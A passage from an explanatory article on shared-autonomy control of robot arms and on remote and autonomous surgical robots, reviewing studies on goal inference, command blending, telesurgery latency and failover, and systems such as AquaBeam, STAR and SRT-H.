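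If the software counts the arm's actual path as evidence, the probability of A rises to 99.5%, even though the person was pushing the other way for the whole step, because the software counts its own movement as the person's. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, warn of this feedback and prevent it by scoring only the person's commands. Using only those commands, one commanded centimetre towards B lowers the probability of A to 89% and the weight to about 0.51. After a second centimetre, the probability of A is 55%, the weight is close to zero, and the person has control again. A real controller would update many times per centimetre, but the pattern would be similar.

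Scoring only the person's commands lets the person correct the error, but the software still makes it. To avoid the error, the software has to account for the bottle. If the shortest clear route to B is 14 centimetres rather than 10, the excess for B is 6 + 9 − 14 = 1 centimetre, the same as for A. The goals are then equally likely, and the software does not intervene.

In *Robot Trajectron V3*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize Javdani and colleagues' method for relying largely on straight-line distance to make predictions. Those predictions can be wrong because they ignore collision avoidance and how the arm is already moving. Song and Li's software learns from examples how a movement is likely to continue, given the objects in view. It predicts the whole path instead of just the goal, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that prediction with the person's latest command.

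People take inefficient paths for reasons other than obstacles. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's volunteers moved the robot one joint at a time, which is a sensible way to simplify a hard task but can make a rule based on distance infer the wrong target. The rule is also unreliable when one object stands behind another. On a perfectly straight path, both objects have zero excess distance until the hand reaches the nearer one, so a small wobble is enough to make the software favour the farther one.

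### How much should the robot help?

For a given level of confidence, a designer can choose how strongly the robot intervenes. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a "timid" setting, in which the robot's share of control rises with confidence but levels off before the software takes full charge, with an "aggressive" one, in which the software takes charge as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Eight students steered a robot arm with camera-tracked body movements to grasp one of two objects. The researchers made the task easy or hard and the robot's prediction right or wrong, and each student tried every combination.

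Wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task, and tasks took 19 seconds longer on average with aggressive help than with timid help. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that this average is misleading because the robot was wrong in half the tasks by design. When the task was hard and the prediction was right, every student was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. The exact figure depends on these tasks and eight people, but any task will have some such threshold. In surgery it would have to be far lower, because a wrong cut does more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

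The results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer automation or manual control. In one, users of a simulated robot preferred to click on a goal and let the software do the rest. In another, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping objects. The first task was hard and the software was much faster at it, while in the second the two modes took about the same time.

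Capping the weight limits the harm from a wrong guess, but it also makes the help slower when the guess is right. In the bottle example, with a cap of 0.4, the person's first push would still move the hand about a quarter of a centimetre closer to B instead of towards A. Some of the students followed the robot's motion in aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer in control. This caused no trouble when the prediction was right, but someone who doesn't know that the software is steering will find it harder to notice when it goes wrong.

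### Helping before the goal is certain

With the entropy rule, the robot gives no help at the start, when both goals are equally likely, even though some movements would help with either goal. If A and B are each 10 centimetres from the hand and 85 degrees apart, moving the hand one centimetre forward, midway between them, brings it about 0.7 centimetres closer to both.

Javdani and colleagues designed a method that can take advantage of this. They treat shared control as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the person's goal. For each possible movement, the software estimates how much cost would remain if the goal were A and how much if it were B, then weights the two by their probabilities:

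expected cost = P(A) × cost if A + P(B) × cost if B

The robot then moves in the direction that lowers this expected cost. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command, which makes the robot less likely to disregard it altogether.

An exact solution would have to consider everything the software might learn later, which is too much to compute. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hindsight optimisation, an approximation that assumes the goal will become known right after the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to see how the person reacts. This suits shared control because the person keeps giving commands anyway and would probably find such tests annoying.

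Ten people with experience in robotics, but not with this system, compared hindsight optimisation with an ordinary blend based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with each system. Both systems predicted the goal in the same way, so the test compared how they helped. People finished significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation.

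The ten participants did not like hindsight optimisation more than the blend, even though it was faster. On a scale from 1 (prefer the blend) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), their average was 2.9. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the blend 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with so few people only a large difference would have been. But Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the faster system, because earlier work had found that people will give up control to save time. One participant had learned to work a little faster with hindsight optimisation but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

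Their recordings suggest a reason. People who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the steering and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot, sometimes even when it was heading for the right object, because they wanted to take a different path. So correctly identifying the goal isn't always enough. Some participants thought they might have come to prefer the faster system with more practice, but a session of three recorded grasps per system was too short to test this.

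### Setting the weight by uncertainty

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) tested a weight based on entropy, like the one in the example. Their software, developed at Amazon, uses a person's joystick input and where they look on the screen to infer which of six items they want. It divides the entropy by its largest possible value, so the result runs from 0 to 1 however many items there are.

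Their software also replaces the simple average with a short-range plan. At each step, it looks for a sequence of movements that stays close to both the person's commands and the likely goals. It gives more weight to the commands when the entropy is high and to the goals when it is low. The plan must also stay within speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Averaging does not guarantee either, as Jabbour, Vulliez and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Predictive Control Approach To Blending In Shared Control*. If the person steers right around a post and the software steers left, the average of these two safe routes runs into the post.

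Twenty people used the system to pick three items from a box in a fixed order. Each item took them 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds with Jabbour and colleagues' method and 24.7 seconds with another that adjusts its help by distance. Joystick input fell by at least 60%. Genua and colleagues did not test plain teleoperation, so the study can't show how much time the help saved compared with having none. Participants also practised on the same task, which may have made their movements unusually easy to predict.

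The new system took less than half as long as the method by Jabbour and colleagues, with no measurable difference in users' ratings. Participants rated their sense of control at 5.7 out of 7 with the new system and 5.8 with the slower method, and rated the two equally predictable.

Entropy also measures only how strongly the software favours one target, not whether that target is the right one. In the bottle example, the weight was high because the software assigned a high probability to A when the person wanted B. Eye tracking might have helped, since the person was probably looking at B. But the odds in favour of A were about 55 to 1, so a glance at B would bring them back to even only if it were about 55 times as likely from someone who wanted B as from someone who wanted A. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested how much eye tracking adds to the joystick signal.

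### A copilot trained in simulation

For some tasks, the goal is obvious and the final millimetre is the hard part. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, trained software to correct the person's movements without ever explicitly estimating the goal. At each step, their "copilot" takes in the person's command and the positions of the robot and the objects, and adds a small correction:

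command = human + scaled correction

The arm follows the person's command plus a scaled correction from the software, so the scale limits how far the software can depart from the command. The software learns these corrections by trial and error in a simulator that rewards it for finishing the task and penalizes it for pressing too hard.

This kind of training needs a simulated person, because the copilot has to practise correcting someone's commands. Sha and colleagues recorded less than five minutes of real teleoperation, including some failed attempts. At each point in the simulation, their program finds recorded commands that resemble the current position, picks one and replays the short stretch of movement that followed. It also adds random disturbances, because the copilot's corrections can push the robot into positions that nobody recorded. The simulated person is crude, but its behaviour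 always stays close to what a real person did.

Twelve novices used the copilot to fit gears together and put pegs into holes, and four experienced operators used it to screw a large nut onto a bolt. The gaps between the parts were under a millimetre. Sha and colleagues report that the copilot raised success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and that operators generally finished faster and felt less strain. Imitation learning also worked better with demonstrations recorded using the copilot than with the same number of successful demonstrations recorded without it.

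In simulation, the copilot helped the less skilled operator more. On a score from 0 to 1 for progress through the task, the simulated person built from the real recordings improved from 0.16 to 0.81 on the nut task, while a simulated near-expert improved from 0.61 to 0.74. On the peg task, the near-expert did slightly worse with help, dropping from 0.99 to 0.93. If an operator is already very good at a task, there is little left to correct and the copilot can get in the way.

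Sha and colleagues assume that people behave the same way with the copilot as without it, though they acknowledge that real users may adapt. A surgical version would also be harder to simulate, because soft tissue is more difficult to reproduce than rigid gears, pegs and nuts.

### Steering a pretrained model

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), the networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, provide another possible source for the robot's half of the blend. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a person's gamepad commands with those of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They did not retrain the model for the blending or try to infer the person's goal. When the person leaves the gamepad alone, the model controls the arm. When the person steers, one of three rules sets the weight:

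- **Takeover:** the person has full control, so *a* is 0.
- **Equal blend:** *a* is 0.5.
- **Agreement:** *a* depends on the angle between the two commands. It is close to 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and close to 0 if they are opposed.

Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They did not know which rule was active.

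| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Workload on the real robot (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | n/a |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |

A model that on its own failed more than nine times out of ten still roughly doubled how often people succeeded on the real robot. It could do parts of the task well, and people steered it past the parts it got wrong. They were actively steering less than half the time.

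Takeover, in which the person and the model take turns without blending their commands, had the highest success rate on the real robot. Zhou and colleagues' pairwise tests compare each rule only with teleoperation or with the model alone, so takeover's lead over the other two rules could be chance. Still, the result gives little reason to think that blending commands is better than letting the person interrupt. In simulation, equal blending was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model, and equal and opposite commands cancel out.

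Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that both blending rules can steer objects into obstacles when the person's and the model's commands lead different ways around them. This can happen under the agreement rule because it still gives the model half the weight when the two commands are at right angles. A person can regain nearly full control by steering directly against the model, but that moves the arm back the way it came.

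Teleoperation was difficult because participants watched through a webcam, had 50 seconds per attempt and failed at once if they knocked anything over. In a separate test on three other tasks, an expert in the same room as the robot succeeded every time by teleoperation, compared with averages of 98% for the agreement rule and 93% for equal blending. With a skilled operator who had a good view, the model could not raise the success rate, though it did save time on one of the tasks.

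### Who wants the help?

None of the 13 people who used Zhou and colleagues' real robot ranked teleoperation first, but a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and a great deal of experience with robot arms did. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. On the real robot, the three assisted methods cut his times by 15.5% with no change in success, but he rated all of them as more work than teleoperation. He is only one person, and he had no training with the assisted methods. However, his preference is consistent with those of the robotics-trained users in Javdani and colleagues' study, who also tended to favour the slower system that left them more in control.

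Surgeons who use da Vinci regularly probably resemble him more than they resemble volunteers who have just picked up a gamepad. They have spent years learning to teleoperate, and they have a three-dimensional view and a control device built for the job. The large gains among novices are therefore weak evidence that blending would help experienced surgeons, though it might help trainees.

One response is to adjust the help to the user. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the weight should depend on confidence in the prediction, confidence in the user, and even who the user is. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes an exploratory study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries chose how to change the arbitration rule by telling the researchers what they wanted.

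The software can also try to detect when someone needs help. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, estimated operators' emotional states from video of their faces, their heart signals and their arm movements. When an operator appeared frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, the software took over one of the two robot arms and moved it to an object, while the operator kept control of the other. In a study of 30 people, this increased the time they spent in focused or happy states by up to 39.7% compared with manual control, but task performance stayed about the same. A surgeon might well look stressed while controlling a bleed, and an instrument that started moving by itself at that moment could cause harm.

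## How does distance change remote surgery?

A surgeon at a console corrects errors by watching the instrument on a screen. If the robot is in another city, the pictures and commands take longer to travel, so the surgeon bases each correction on a slightly outdated picture, and the robot receives it late. The connection can also fail, and a surgeon 1,000 kilometres away can't take over at the operating table.

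### Where the delay comes from

Latency is the delay between when the surgeon moves and when they see the result. The console measures the surgeon's hand movement and sends a command over the network to the robot, which moves. A camera films the movement, an encoder compresses the video, the network carries it back, and a decoder decompresses it for the screen.

Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, timed parts of the delay during 18 operations. The round trip through the network took 38 milliseconds on average, encoding and decoding took 20, and the display took 21. The total was about 80 milliseconds, not counting the time the robot needs to move.

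Only the network's share of the delay grows with distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a round trip between Beijing and Urumqi, 2,800 kilometres apart, takes at least 28 milliseconds. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured 47.5 milliseconds in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*. Many published figures cover only the network delay, so they look misleadingly low when compared with a safety limit that also includes video delay.

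### Why surgeons slow down

If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres per second and the latency is 300 milliseconds, its tip is 6 millimetres ahead of its image on the surgeon's screen. A surgeon who stops when the tip seems to reach the cystic duct has already gone 6 millimetres too far, and may overshoot again on the way back. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review for the finding that short delays hardly affect the approach to a target, while longer ones make it swing back and forth.

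The surgeon can move more slowly. With a 300-millisecond delay, the error at 5 millimetres per second is only 1.5 millimetres. The surgeon can also move a short way, stop until the picture catches up, and then move again, which engineers call "move and wait". Each stop lasts at least one full delay, so 20 stops add at least 6 seconds. Waiting helps less when the tissue is moving or a vessel is bleeding.

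### When the handle pushes back late

Some consoles have motors in the handles that let the surgeon feel the instrument press on tissue. With a delay, the force belongs to an earlier position:

force felt now = stiffness × depth one delay ago

Suppose the tissue has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, and the surgeon pushes in 5 millimetres at 10 millimetres per second, then withdraws at the same speed. Without a delay, the hand puts in 12.5 millijoules of energy and gets the same amount back. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the force on the hand is too weak on the way in and mostly too strong on the way out, so the hand puts in 8 millijoules and gets back 16.5. The handle's motors supply the difference. If the hand doesn't absorb this extra energy, the handle flies outwards, the instrument follows it, and the two can start to oscillate.

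One remedy is to make the connection *passive*, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (2024) uses a method that sends mixtures of velocity and force instead of sending each separately:

outgoing wave = (b × velocity + force) / √(2b)

returning wave = (b × velocity − force) / √(2b)

Here *b* is a constant that the designer chooses. Half the difference between the squares of the two waves equals force times velocity, which is the power going into the connection. A constant delay stores the energy for a while but can't add to it. But the method makes hard contact feel softer, and the guarantee that delay adds no energy is easy to lose in practice. According to the review *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020), a controller designed to work continuously may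 stop being passive when a computer runs it in steps.

### How much delay is too much?

Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, tested 34 people, from medical students to senior surgeons, at delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. The targets sat on a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute, roughly as a patient's breathing moves organs. Times for the first four delays, in seconds, were:

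| Task | 0 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put forceps into numbered holes | 18.8 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Pick up a rope at its marks | 39.6 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Move sticks with one hand | 27.2 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Pass rings from hand to hand | 40.7 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |

A delay of 150 milliseconds increased task time by between 36% and 56%. Faults, such as dropped sticks, rose steeply only between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Nankaku and colleagues suggest that people may have limited faults by taking longer. Everyone experienced the delays in increasing order, so practice may have made the effect look smaller, or tiredness may have made it look larger.

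The study concludes that a delay of 100 milliseconds or less may be acceptable, partly because experienced robotic surgeons with that delay did about as well as less experienced people with none. Only five experienced surgeons were tested, and they were slower than the young surgeons on the rope task. The comparison is also an odd standard for remote surgery, because there is little reason to bring in an expert remotely if the delay reduces their performance to a junior's level.

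Other studies put the limit much higher. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, a review, describes an early experiment in which a surgeon in Baltimore worked on tasks in Singapore and found delays under 700 milliseconds acceptable. It also describes an experiment in Canada with the ZEUS surgical robot, in which the researchers put the maximum at about 600 milliseconds. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, 16 surgeons operated on pigs. Delays of up to 200 milliseconds did not significantly change operating times, but the supervising surgeons tended to give lower ratings at delays of 150 milliseconds or more.

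These results differ partly because the tasks do. Nankaku and colleagues' platform could shift by nearly 2 millimetres in 150 milliseconds, whereas a surgeon can wait if the target stays still. A delay that is harmless while the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver could be dangerous during a search for a bleeding vessel. The studies also use different measures of the effects of delay, including speed, errors and the surgeon's opinion.

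Software can recover some of the time lost to signal delay by showing the surgeon where the instruments should be by now. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports that stitching took 343 seconds with a 5-millisecond delay, 405 at 300 milliseconds and 707 at 900. The predictive software saved 17 seconds at 300 milliseconds and 69 at 900. It can work out the instruments' positions from the surgeon's commands, but it can't use those commands to predict that a vessel is about to bleed.

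### New York to Strasbourg, 2001

In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) reports that the operation took 54 minutes, with a steady delay of 155 milliseconds and no complications. The patient went home after 48 hours.

In the first remote gallbladder operation, the surgeons worked from a telecommunications company's office in Manhattan because most hospitals lacked the right connection. They had a reserved fibre line with an identical backup, and the robot's commands took priority over the video. They freed the duct and artery and detached the gallbladder. The bedside team in Strasbourg inserted the instruments, exposed the structures and applied the clips, so people beside the patient still performed one of the most dangerous steps.

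Progress was slow for the next 20 years, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limits of the robots and unstable telecommunications.

### The clinical evidence since 2024

Most of the recent evidence comes from small studies with no comparison group. Tai and colleagues report 18 operations to remove prostates or kidney tumours. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations of different kinds between two hospitals in São Paulo. Wang and colleagues carried out the first randomised trial, also of prostate and kidney operations.

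| Study | Remote operations | Distance | Reported delay | Switched to local control | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450 to 2,200 km | 17 to 53 ms (network) | 0 | 4 patients, including fever, infection and pain |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | 1,000 to 2,800 km | 20 to 48 ms (network) | 0 | 1 heart attack |
| Artifon and colleagues | 5 | 5 km | 12 ms (from the console) | 1 | 1 patient with swelling and pain |

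The complication counts are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues left out the milder grades, and all the complications in the other two studies were of those grades.

One trial randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery at five Chinese hospitals. Nine withdrew, most of them to have surgery with the da Vinci robot instead. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure was due to a crushed cable, discovered before the anaesthetic, which delayed the patient's surgery by three days. The paper's headline figures of 36 out of 36 for remote surgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery include estimated results for the patients who withdrew.

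The trial is good evidence that remote surgery can work over a fast, reserved line, but it could not rule out a modest increase in failures. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to call remote surgery no worse if its success rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery. Even 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves, and they knew which operations were remote. Wang and colleagues suspect this knowledge is why surgeons rated remote operations as less work than local ones. Some authors worked for the robot's manufacturer.

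Few studies compare remote surgery with local surgery. *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* searched for such comparisons up to August 2025 and found one eligible study among 5,737 records. That study looked back at 80 remote and 80 local operations on broken pelvises and found similar complications and recovery.

Surgeons have since worked over longer distances and in more countries. In March 2026, The London Clinic (2026) announced that its surgeon had operated on a patient 2,400 kilometres away in Gibraltar. On 25 October, a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient in a hospital 56 kilometres away, after ten operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* reports that the FDA allowed the Florida operation as research, without approving the system for ordinary use.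 Single successes like these are little evidence of how often a connection would fail.

### When the link fails

Hospitals prepare several backups in case the connection fails. Tai and colleagues used software to switch between a reserved line, commercial broadband and a 5G mobile network. The plan in *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery* was to switch automatically from 5G to fibre, and to pause if both failed. A scrubbed breast surgeon stood beside the patient and could convert to open surgery. Wang and colleagues kept a second console in the operating room so that a local surgeon could continue with the same robot.

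Artifon and colleagues had to use their plan late in a prostate removal, when a cable came loose at the patient's end and the robot stopped receiving commands. The network between the hospitals was still working, so a second network would not have helped. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without complications. In another of their operations, the power failed briefly, and a backup supply kept the robot running. The failure in Wang and colleagues' trial also involved a cable inside a hospital, so checking the local equipment may matter as much as having a second long-distance line.

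Other teams have not had to use their backup plans. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes two chest operations in Brazil in which the team planned to switch to local control if the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds, but the delay never exceeded that limit.

If the link fails, the robot can hold still or withdraw its instruments until another link or a person takes over. Holding still requires only an automatic rule that stops the robot and switches off any cutting current once it determines that the link is lost. Nankaku and colleagues' console sent 1,000 position commands per second, so a robot can detect a gap almost at once, but it has to wait long enough to tell a lost link from a late message. The surgeon's handles may have moved while the link was down, so the surgeon has to line them up with the instruments again when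 it returns, or the arm could jump.

Holding still can cause harm, because a gripper pulling on the gallbladder keeps pulling while the patient breathes. But withdrawing can be worse. If the jaws hold tissue, pulling them out will tear it, and if they are closed on a bleeding vessel, opening them restarts the bleeding. To withdraw safely, software would have to recognise what each instrument is touching and choose how to remove it, which requires some autonomy.

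The other two responses, switching to a backup link and relying on a bedside surgeon, don't require the robot to make surgical decisions. Software can switch links without knowing anything about the operation, and a bedside surgeon supplies the judgement in person. Without a surgeon there, as on a space mission, the robot would have to control bleeding and either finish the operation or make the patient safe, which would take far more autonomy than a rule for stopping. A virtual fixture on the patient's side is a more modest use of software, and it can respond to a dangerous movement without waiting for the surgeon to see it.

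### Access, staffing and cost

The main argument for remote surgery is that specialists are scarce and far from many of the patients who need them. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, reports more than 1.4 million new cases of the disease a year and notes that many poorer countries have too few trained surgeons to make full use of the robots they own. Wang and colleagues write that China's best hospitals are in large cities, so patients elsewhere face long journeys and waits.

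Current practice requires a capable surgeon at both ends. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* examined guidance from surgical societies and found none that discusses operating without a local surgeon and staff. The Clinical Robotic Surgery Association's recommendations of July 2026, according to Libnanews' *Téléchirurgie*, call for a qualified practitioner at the patient's side and for the team to agree beforehand on who makes which decisions if something fails. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* adds engineers at both sites who know the robot and a separate phone link for emergencies.

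The need for a bedside surgeon weakens the case that remote surgery improves access, but only partly. The bedside surgeon must be able to finish the operation safely, perhaps by opening the patient up, but doesn't have to be as good as the specialist at the delicate part. In Brazil, however, Artifon and colleagues chose bedside surgeons who were experienced in robotic surgery and could complete the whole procedure alone. The local hospital also needs the right equipment. After the throat operation in their series, the bedside surgeon said only that the arrangement's safety "depends", because the hospital lacked adequate equipment for head and neck surgery.

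Vulnerability to network attacks is a further objection. *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* lists radio jamming, fake base stations and attacks that overload a 5G connection. Japan's 2022 guidelines require encryption, which makes the commands much harder to read or alter but can't stop someone from blocking them. The defence against jamming is therefore a wired backup and a surgeon at the bedside, as it is for a broken cable.

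Remote surgery also requires paying for a connection, a second team and technical staff on top of the robot. In 2002, Marescaux and colleagues put the cost of a reserved line at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Connections have become cheaper since, but the cost per operation still depends on how often a hospital uses them. At the 2002 price, a hospital doing 100 remote operations a year would pay $1,000 to $2,000 per operation for the line, while one doing five would pay $20,000 to $40,000, which would probably be enough to fly the specialist in instead.

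## What can surgical robots do on their own?

A robot that could operate by itself would need neither a fast connection nor a remote specialist. Some robots already do part of an operation on patients by themselves. They mill bone for joint replacements or remove prostate tissue, following a plan the surgeon has approved. Robots that sew, clip and cut soft tissue without a person at the controls are still at the research stage and have mostly been tested on animal organs and in simulators.

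### Milling a knee

TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, shapes the thigh bone and shin bone to fit an artificial knee. Software builds a three-dimensional model of both bones from a CT scan, and the surgeon chooses the implant and its position. In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, fixes the leg to the robot and touches a probe to a series of points on each bone. The software uses those points to match the scan to the real bone. The robot then mills the bone to the planned shape while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it. If the bone shifts, the robot pauses and the surgeon has to repeat the matching.

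Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA*, tested a knee-replacement robot on 115 patients at six American hospitals. None had any of the serious injuries the study tracked, such as a torn ligament or a damaged nerve or blood vessel. In 11% of patients, the leg's alignment was more than 3 degrees off the plan, compared with 32% in published results for surgery by hand. However, the study had no comparison group of its own, so some of that difference may come from the choice of patients. Closer alignment to the plan also doesn't guarantee less pain.

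### Removing prostate tissue with a water jet

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the urethra, the tube that drains the bladder. The AquaBeam robot removes the excess tissue with a fast jet of salt water. The surgeon places an ultrasound probe in the rectum and a nozzle in the urethra, then marks on the ultrasound image which tissue to remove and which to spare. The robot moves the nozzle and adjusts the jet to cut to the marked depth. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) grade AquaBeam at level 2 and call it the first robot cleared by the FDA that removes tissue autonomously, by which they presumably mean soft tissue.

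The evidence for AquaBeam is better than for the knee robot because there was a randomised trial. *WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared AquaBeam in 181 men with the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the tissue away with a heated wire. After six months, symptoms had improved by about 17 points on a 35-point scale with the robot and 15 with the standard operation. Complications that counted towards the safety measure affected 26% of men in the robot group and 42% in the other. Among sexually active men, 10% could no longer ejaculate after the robotic procedure, compared with 36% after the standard one.

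The robot removed the tissue with a water jet in 4 minutes on average, while surgeons using a heated wire took 27. But the whole operation took 33 minutes with the robot and 36 without it. The autonomous cutting took up about an eighth of the robotic operation. People spent the rest positioning the equipment, drawing the plan and controlling bleeding, since a water jet doesn't seal blood vessels as a heated wire does.

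### Why these operations came first

In both operations, the plan stays valid while the robot carries it out. Bone doesn't deform, so once the leg is fixed in place, matching the plan to the bone once can be enough for the whole cut. The surgeon can check the match beforehand by touching a few known points. The prostate is soft, but the surrounding tissue holds it roughly in place, the ultrasound shows it throughout, and the cutting takes only a few minutes.

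Neither robot has to grasp anything or pull it into position, because a milling tool or a jet can remove material where it lies. This avoids much of the stretching and slipping that makes soft tissue hard to plan for. Stopping partway is also fairly safe, since a surgeon can finish a half-milled bone by hand and turning off the jet only leaves some tissue behind.

Removing a gallbladder differs on all of these points. Nobody can plan the whole operation in advance, the tissue moves whenever an instrument pulls on it, and a robot that stops with a clip half closed may leave a vessel bleeding.

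### Sewing bowel in pigs

The best-known attempt at autonomous soft-tissue surgery is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two cut ends of bowel together. The join has to be watertight, because bowel contents that leak into the abdomen can cause a fatal infection. Evenly spaced stitches help prevent leaks.

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of STAR, which stitched bowel exposed in open surgery. A near-infrared camera tracked fluorescent marks on the tissue as it moved. Software planned where the stitches should go, and the robot placed them with a motorised sewing tool. On pig bowel outside the body, STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot. The team then used STAR on living pigs. About 60% of that work needed no adjustment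 by a person, and the rest needed small corrections.

In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) moved to keyhole surgery, where the view is narrower and the instruments have less room. The software proposed several stitching plans, the operator selected one, and the robot carried it out, updating its picture of the tissue as it went. The researchers followed the pigs for a week. STAR was again more consistent than surgeons, but in living animals a person had to correct about a third of the stitches, so the operator has to watch every one.

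*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, concludes that such experiments have changed the clinical question from whether autonomy is useful to where it is safe. That seems fair for the quality of a stitch but is less clear for the safety of an operation. A machine should be best at consistency, and the comparison did not cover the cutting before the sewing or the decision to operate.

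### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

STAR's engineers designed it around one task and a special tool. SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins University system that learned to clip and cut by imitating people, used a da Vinci research robot and ordinary camera images. The phase it performed has 17 tasks and starts once someone has cleared the tissue around the cystic duct and artery. The robot first takes hold of the gallbladder. It then places three clips and makes one cut on both the duct and the artery, withdrawing the instrument after each clip or cut. Each withdrawal counts as a task, so there are eight tasks for the duct and eight for the artery.

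The two networks divide the work as follows:

1. The high-level network takes in the camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as to place the next clip on the duct.
2. The low-level network takes in the images and that instruction, and produces a short stretch of movement for the arms.
3. The high-level network looks at the new images. If the task is finished, it issues the next one.
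4. If something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as an instruction to move one gripper to the left, and the low-level network carries that out before trying again.

Kim and colleagues linked the networks with instructions in words, which makes the controller easier to follow than one that turns images straight into motion. A person can read the instruction and see whether the robot is attempting the wrong action or performing the right one badly.

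By correcting its mistakes, a robot can largely offset the build-up of errors over 17 tasks. If it gets each task right on 95% of attempts, it would finish all 17 in about 42% of runs without retries. That rises to about 99.8% if it notices every failure and can attempt each task up to three times, with the same chance of success each time. This works only for mistakes the robot can undo, such as a missed grasp, and not for those it can't, such as cutting the main bile duct.

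The group's training recordings, which include recoveries, closely match the description of *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset from 34 pig gallbladders. Its more than 18,000 demonstrations last about 20 hours in total, or four seconds each on average. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* gives 17 hours for the video used to train SRT-H. Dividing the demonstrations evenly would give about 530 per gallbladder, or 31 for each task on each organ. Although the dataset contains many movements, 34 healthy pig organs can't include many of the unusual arteries, inflamed tissues and scarring that a surgeon meets in patients.

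A person also had to change the robot's instruments, because clipping and cutting require different tools. News coverage overstated the achievement. Electronics360, a trade publication, reported that SRT-H could perform gallbladder surgery with "100% accuracy", although the robot did not expose the tubes or peel the gallbladder off the liver. Someone had already done most of the work of finding the right tubes before SRT-H started, and most bile duct injuries originate in that step.

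### What eight successes out of eight can show

SRT-H finished the phase on all eight gallbladders, but a robot that often fails can also have a good run. If its true success rate is *p*, and the organs are independent of each other, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself eight times:

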